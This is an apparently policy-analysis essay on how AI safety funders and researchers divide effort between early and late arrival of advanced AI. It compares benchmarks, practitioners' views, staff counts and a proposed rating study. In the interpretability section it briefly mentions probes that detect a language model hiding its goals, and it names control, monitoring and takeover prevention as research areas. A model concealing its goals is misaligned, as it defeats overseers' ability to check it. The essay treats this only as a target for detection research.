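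Longview Philanthropy, Founders Pledge and Schmidt Sciences also support AI safety work, but a limited search found no first-hand statement from any of them about how their timelines affect their grants. They may well have internal policies. Funders have ordinary reasons not to publish these, including that applicants would start describing every project in the funder's preferred terms.

### Three ways to organise the choice

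Coefficient Giving has a separate team for short timelines, which makes somebody responsible for asking what would be needed if AI arrived in 2028. Without it, emergency projects that span policy, security and technical research could end up being no thematic team's responsibility, and a busy grantmaker could keep postponing them in favour of easier renewals. Like a separate budget for a worldview, the team also allows one type of work to be funded without having to beat every alternative. But the number of such projects should still depend on the evidence about how likely an early arrival is.

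A separate team for short timelines may increase an organisation's spending on them by less than the team's budget. Suppose thematic teams spend $900 million, 40 percent of it on short timelines, and a new team adds $100 million for short timelines. The overall short-timelines share rises to 46 percent. But if the thematic teams cut their own share to a third because they think the new team is covering short timelines, the overall share stays at 40 percent. Coefficient Giving has published neither the team's budget nor the thematic teams' shares, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to what happened.

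Thematic teams that hedge on their own know their subjects, so a policy grantmaker can compare an emergency bill with support for a junior politician much better than a central planner can. The drawback is that the organisation may end up with an overall split that nobody chose. Suppose three teams have budgets of $500 million, $300 million and $200 million, and put 30, 50 and 70 percent into short timelines. The overall share for short timelines is 44 percent. If the third team's budget doubles because it finds more good applicants, that share rises to about 48 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind about when AI will arrive.

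An organisation can correct for this by having grantmakers estimate what each grant would achieve if AI arrived in 2028, 2035 or 2045, then adding up the estimates for each date once a year. The estimates would be rough, and grants that help at several dates would need to count towards each. But the organisation's leaders could compare the totals with their intentions, which they can't do with a total for "technical safety".

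Independent funders can act on beliefs that a large organisation would average with others. Colbourn didn't have to persuade a committee that the next few years were decisive, and a donor who expects AI in 2045 could likewise ignore the present rush. But these donors add real variety only if they give enough to sustain whole projects. A group that gets 80 percent of its budget from Coefficient Giving and 20 percent from a donor with longer timelines will probably plan around what Coefficient Giving wants, because it couldn't survive without that 80 percent.

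The joint grant rounds at Lightcone Commons combine some features of one large funder and many small ones. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. A donor could give 70 percent of the weight to someone who expects AI before 2030 and 30 percent to someone who expects it in the 2040s, without judging every project personally. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving, which reduces the temptation to hold back and let someone else pay. For example, funders giving $10 million and $5 million would pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a $300,000 project.

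The first of these rounds was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, at most about 2.5 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. It can offer donors a choice of timelines only if its evaluators have different timelines. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has used the same process for years, and twelve evaluators advised Tallinn in 2025. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names nine of them and their tracks but doesn't give their timelines, so a donor who wanted to balance short and long timelines would have had to find these out separately.

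## Whether the field is too concentrated on early arrival

Somebody who thinks AI safety puts too much effort into early arrival may mean that the share of effort spent on it exceeds any of three benchmarks: the probability of early arrival, the scenario weight (that probability multiplied by leverage), or the share that would do the most good given diminishing returns. The share can exceed one benchmark but fall below another, so people who seem to disagree about the field may only be using different benchmarks.

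### Three benchmarks for one allocation

Suppose the field puts 30 percent of its effort into AI arriving before 2029, 30 percent into 2029–2032, and 20 percent into each of the two later periods. The table compares these hypothetical shares with benchmarks built from Levin's figures. His shares of decision importance stand in for raw probabilities, and his leverage-adjusted shares are the scenario weights. The best split has to leave out neglectedness, but nobody knows how much of Levin's multipliers comes from it. The last column assumes it accounts for half of each multiplier on a log scale, so a multiplier of 3 shrinks to its square root, about 1.73.

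| Period | Invented allocation | Raw probability | Scenario weight | Best split of total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 30% | 15% | 44% | 28% |
| 2029–2032 | 30% | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 20% | 40% | 13% | 25% |

The share of effort this field puts into the early-arrival scenario is twice that scenario's raw probability, two thirds of its scenario weight, and close to the best split. Raw probability ignores leverage, and scenario weights apply only to the next unit of effort, so the best split is the right benchmark for a whole field, although it is the hardest of the three to calculate.

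All three benchmarks change when forecasts do. Someone who now puts 30 percent of decision importance before 2029, after the AI Futures Project's November update, would find that the same field's split exactly matches raw probability. But the best share for the early period would rise to 48 percent, so a field that had the balance about right in the summer would be putting too little effort into early arrival by the end of the year.

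Judging the field by its current spending can also mislead, because the best split covers all the effort made by each deadline, and most of the effort for a late arrival can come later. Suppose the field spends the same amount in each of the next ten years, and only work done in 2027 and 2028 can help if AI arrives before 2029. If work on early arrival should get 15 percent of the ten-year total, that is one and a half years' spending, or 75 percent of the spending in 2027 and 2028. If spending grows over the decade, early arrival should get an even larger share of those two years' spending.

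So a field could put three quarters of this year's money into early arrival without neglecting later dates, provided that work aimed at those dates loses nothing by waiting. But some of that work, such as building a research community, loses a great deal. The complaint that too much money goes to early arrival is therefore most useful when narrowed to the claim that slow projects which have to start now lack money or people, even though the next unit of effort would do more good there.

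### What people in the field think

Ord's complaint is close to this narrower version. He suspects that the AI safety community has gone beyond hedging and is betting on an early arrival, but he isn't sure because the whole portfolio is hard to see. He bases this suspicion on seeing many more pleas for work on very short timelines than for work on long ones. That is weak evidence about the work itself, since people often plead for something because nobody is doing it.

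In January 2026, in the EA Forum thread *Propose a debate topic*, Ord suggested that the forum debate whether effective altruists give too little weight to longer timelines. Someone replied that the community's median forecast seemed fine and that only certain organisations and individuals had gone to extremes. Ord answered that even if the median is right, too little work addresses the half of cases in which AI arrives after it.

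Half of the cases don't need to get half of the effort, though. On Levin's figures, half of decision importance falls after about the end of 2034. That later half has 23 percent of the scenario weight and gets about 35 percent of total effort under the best split in the table. Ord could still be right that the later half gets too little, but only if the field gives it well under half of its effort.

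By July, Toby Ord thought some of his colleagues and friends had gone "a little bit too overboard" in their confidence about short timelines, but that people in government were making the bigger mistake by giving such timelines substantially too little attention (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*).

If Ord is right that governments neglect early arrival, the safety community has some reason to concentrate on it, because a small group that wants the world's total effort to be balanced should do what the larger players leave out. But this reasoning holds only if governments are doing something useful about late arrival. A government that ignores AI arriving in 2028 may also be ignoring AI arriving in 2045, in which case there is no government work on late arrival for the community to balance.

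In the interview, Ord mainly objects to telling everyone to choose work with quick results. Wiblin summarizes his argument with the example of a slow project that would do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternatives, so that even a 50 percent chance of finishing too late would matter little. Ratios that large must be rare, and are most plausible for someone with an unusual opportunity, such as a realistic chance of negotiating a treaty or founding a field.

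He also thinks people avoid slow projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI arrived just before the work paid off. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt had the opposite worry, that people would avoid preparing for early arrival because it would probably look silly afterwards. Preparing for early arrival has since become respectable. If the fear of looking foolish influences what people work on, it probably now pushes them towards short timelines, which makes Ord's suspicion somewhat more believable. Neither he nor Cotton-Barratt measured the effect.

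Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines, which is a recommendation rather than a claim about what the field does now. He means most people, or at least most of the labour supply weighted by quality. Suppose a field has 100 experienced researchers and 400 junior ones, and an experienced researcher counts for five juniors. If all the experienced researchers prepare for an early arrival and all the juniors for a late one, then 56 percent of the quality-weighted labour is on short timelines, but only 20 percent of the people. The field would be following Greenblatt's advice by the quality-weighted measure, even though a headcount would suggest otherwise.

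Levin doubts that there is much of an imbalance. After working out his leverage-weighted distribution for the newsletter Multiplier, he wrote that he wasn't sure the field was especially far from it. He works for the field's largest funder, so he sees more of the portfolio than most people do, but he gave no figures. His impression is also compatible with Ord's suspicion. If the field does put about 44 percent of its effort into arrival before 2029, its share is nearly three times Levin's raw share for the period and well above the 28 percent in the table's best split.

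Michael Dickens thinks the field leans towards work suited to late arrival. The research group Rethink Priorities commissioned him to write *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, which covers 34 areas of work and 77 organisations. According to its executive summary, which Rethink Priorities drafted and he edited, much current work is most useful if AI is more than 15 years away, although forecasts give a 25 to 75 percent chance that it will arrive within 5 to 10 years. The summary lists several kinds of non-technical work as underfunded for short timelines, including demonstrations of dangerous capabilities for decision-makers and bipartisan advocacy.

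Dickens's reasoning is mostly about policy. He thinks the ideal approach would be to spend 10 to 20 years building a field of AI policy, wait for experts to reach a consensus, and then campaign for what they agree on. That would probably be too late, so he wants more people drafting laws and talking to legislators now. He cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate. The executive summary adds what it calls a quick estimate that putting safety ideas into practice gets less than 10 percent as much funding as research.

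Dickens acknowledges that he spent three months on the report, gave some topics only an hour, and has no background in policy. He concentrated on advocacy and on how AI will affect animals, and did not seriously try to measure how much work goes into research compared with policy and advocacy. His claim about the 15-year horizon is therefore an informed judgement about kinds of work, not a measurement of the field.

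*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) extends the argument to problems that would remain even if researchers learned to align AI, such as mass unemployment, AI welfare, and the gradual loss of human influence. Most research agendas on these problems assume that the way to solve them is more research. In a reply to Ord, Dickens said that this strategy only makes sense on long timelines, and that he had seen almost no reports on such problems that asked how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. He therefore rejected Ord's view that the community is already hedging strongly against an early arrival. Dickens wrote both the reply and the landscape report, so they count as one person's assessment.

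Ord and Dickens seem to contradict each other because they are looking at different features of the work. A project can study today's systems and still take many years to produce useful results. For example, research into exactly how a current language model produces its answers studies a system from 2026, so Ord might consider it tailored to the present. But the research may need 15 years to succeed, so Dickens might consider it suited only to long timelines. A field full of such projects would be poorly prepared for both an early and a late arrival, because the results would come too late for 2028 and might describe an obsolete kind of system by 2045.

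### What the available counts measure

The field is growing too fast for anyone to know its makeup from memory. By one person's count in September 2025, about 620 people worked full-time or the equivalent on technical safety at 68 organisations, and about 490 worked on governance, policy and advocacy at 45. The same person estimated 300 and 100 for 2022, so non-technical work grew from about a quarter of the field to more than two fifths in three years.

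These totals are rough. The count covers people at organisations known for AI safety and misses those who do similar research elsewhere. It lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but someone who works there estimated 18. It lists 25 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member thought perhaps a quarter did relevant work. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other.

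The count gives each organisation a research category, which is only a rough guide to the arrival dates its work assumes. About 218 of the 620 technical staff are in categories closely tied to present systems: the safety of language models, testing, security, control, and monitoring of models' written reasoning. About 14 work on abstract theory or on kinds of AI that nobody has built yet. The remaining 390 or so could belong to either group, including 122 in interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, and 210 under "miscellaneous". If "early" means tied to present systems, the early share of technical work is between 35 and 98 percent.

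The non-technical list is a partial check on Dickens. It labels about 161 people as doing research and 79 as doing advocacy, a ratio of about two to one. Another 223 come under "governance", which includes officials at government institutes as well as policy researchers. Counting all of them as researchers would raise the ratio to nearly five to one, so Green-Lowe's three to one looks reasonable. The ratio is weak evidence about timelines, because a researcher might be writing clauses for a bill that Congress will vote on next year, while an advocate might be building a movement that becomes influential in the 2030s.

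Publications give a more detailed picture of technical work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third in an annual series that sorts the field's output by research agenda. It has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, partly because the reviewers looked harder. They spent about two hours on each entry and say they aren't specialists in most of the topics.

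The review's section on testing, for example, counts 34 papers on measuring capabilities, 13 on how well AI can act on its own, 11 on whether models understand their own situation, 6 on weapons of mass destruction, and 5 on measuring progress towards human-level generality. All of this is research on existing models, but a paper count gives a two-week experiment the same weight as a five-year programme. The review doesn't collect funding figures either, so it can't show whether the agendas with many papers also get most of the money.

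Grant databases record money, but they sort it by subject and recipient rather than by timeline. A single judgement about one recipient can change the apparent early share from about a quarter to about three quarters, as it did with the three large Coefficient Giving grants.

### Why projects are hard to sort by date

Interpretability is a good example of the difficulty because people pursue it for two purposes. One is what the *Shallow Review* calls pragmatic interpretability, which applies fairly simple tools to urgent problems. One such tool is a probe, a small program trained to detect something in a model's internal activity, such as signs that the model is hiding its goals. Researchers hope to put monitoring tools like this into use quickly. The other purpose is to produce a complete account of how the model works, which would take much longer.

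A single project can help on both short and long timelines. Suppose a team building a probe for hidden goals also discovers how models represent goals in general. If AI arrives in 2028, a developer could be using the probe. If it arrives in 2045, the probe will be useless, but the discovery may have become part of a theory that applies to many systems. A grant database would list the project once, under "interpretability", and anyone who had to label it "short" or "long" would ignore half of its value.

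Even abstract theory may have some value on short timelines. If AI takes over AI research in 2028, it could perhaps finish research programmes that people had left half-done, and an outlined programme would be more likely to get attention than one nobody had thought of. A critic of this argument agreed that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but thought short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. A rater who accepted the critic's estimate would classify nearly all theory under late arrival, but one who accepted the original argument might not.

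A team's stated timeline doesn't reliably show when its work would be most useful. A team may say it is preparing for 2028 because its staff expect AI to arrive then, while doing work that would be more useful in 2035. Another may avoid mentioning timelines because its members disagree. Grant applicants may describe their work in whatever terms a funder prefers.

The right balance also differs by resource. For preventing takeover, Forethought advises skilled people to focus on earlier dates than funders do. A field whose researchers mostly prepared for 2028 while its money mostly went to organisations that would matter in 2035 could be following this advice, but you couldn't tell from a single total that combined people and money.

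### A study that could measure the balance

Delaney suggested analysing how the safety community divides its effort between different timelines, but nobody seems to have published such an analysis. He also invited EA Forum readers to vote on whether to devote more resources to shorter or longer timelines, but a vote can't show how effort is currently divided.

One of his readers proposed a matrix with kinds of work as rows, arrival dates as columns, and an estimate of leverage in each cell, even if only "high", "medium" or "low". This would be a good start, and comparing it with current spending could reveal gaps. But projects of the same kind, such as two interpretability projects, may suit very different arrival dates, so a study of the field's balance should rate projects individually.

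The sample could come from a year of grants by the main funders, plus projects inside AI companies, whose teams don't depend on grants. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together had about 90 technical safety staff in the 2025 count. If ten grants account for half the money, the study should rate all ten and a random sample of the others. If that sample contains 140 grants of similar size, and their early shares typically differ from the average by 30 percentage points, chance would shift the estimate of the field's total early share by no more than about 2.5 points either way in most samples.

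Someone outside the rating panel would then write a one-page description of each project, covering what it will produce, when, and with how many people. The description would leave out the funder, the recipient and any mention of when either expects AI, because a rater who knows a team expects AI in 2028 may assume its work suits 2028. Raters will recognise some famous projects anyway, so the study should also report its results without those.

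Several raters with different timelines would score how much good each project would do if AI arrived in 2028, 2035 or 2045. Let $v_{g,t}$ be the average score of project *g* for date *t*, and $c_g$ its cost. The share of the field's money going to that date is

$$S_t = \frac{\sum_g c_g\, r_{g,t}}{\sum_g c_g}, \qquad r_{g,t} = \frac{v_{g,t}}{\sum_s v_{g,s}} .$$

This divides each project's cost among the dates in proportion to its scores, so nobody has to label the project as short or long. Replacing cost with years of staff time gives the share of labour. The next table shows three invented projects for which the two measures give different results.

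| Project | Cost | Staff-years | Score for 2028 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for current models | $60 million | 100 | 6 / 3 / 1 |
| Training for policy staff | $30 million | 200 | 2 / 4 / 4 |
| New research community | $10 million | 100 | 0 / 3 / 7 |
| **Share of money** | | | 42% / 33% / 25% |
| **Share of staff time** | | | 25% / 35% / 40% |

This small field concentrates its money on 2028, because safeguards for current models need expensive computing, but it concentrates its staff time on 2045. Reading only one of the two rows could give a misleading picture of the field's priorities.

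The raters should also estimate how much of the project's value would be lost if it started three years later. That would separate late-arrival work that has to begin now from work that can wait, which the date scores alone can't do. If most of the money for 2045 went to work that could wait, Ord's worry about slow projects would be better founded than the total for 2045 suggested.

The ratings would probably be less accurate than the sampling. Ten raters could agree with each other and all be wrong about how quickly policy research has an effect. The study could check for this by also having raters score projects from 2018, using only what people knew then, and comparing the scores with what the projects had achieved by 2026. If raters couldn't agree even roughly on when typical projects would help, the study would still show that nobody's impression of the field's balance deserves much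 trust.

An accurate measurement would settle the argument only if it fell outside the range of benchmarks. In the example built from Levin's figures, the benchmarks for arrival before 2029 ran from 15 to 44 percent, so Ord and Greenblatt could still disagree about a field at 30 percent. A result of 10 or 80 percent would settle it, though even 80 percent might be defensible for a year or two if work for later arrival could wait.

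A funder can run an easier test on its own applications by comparing the weakest early project it accepted with the strongest slow one it rejected. Suppose that on short, medium and long timelines, the early project scores 6, 3 and 1 per dollar and the slow one scores 0, 5 and 9. If the funder gives those timelines probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent, the early project has an expected score of 3.3 and the slow one 4.7. The funder should have chosen the slow project, and is too concentrated on early arrival by its own standards. With probabilities of 60, 25 and 15 percent, the early project has the higher expected score, 4.5 to 2.6. The funder doesn't have to estimate what the rest of the field is doing beyond what the scores already include, but the test can't detect slow projects that nobody has proposed.
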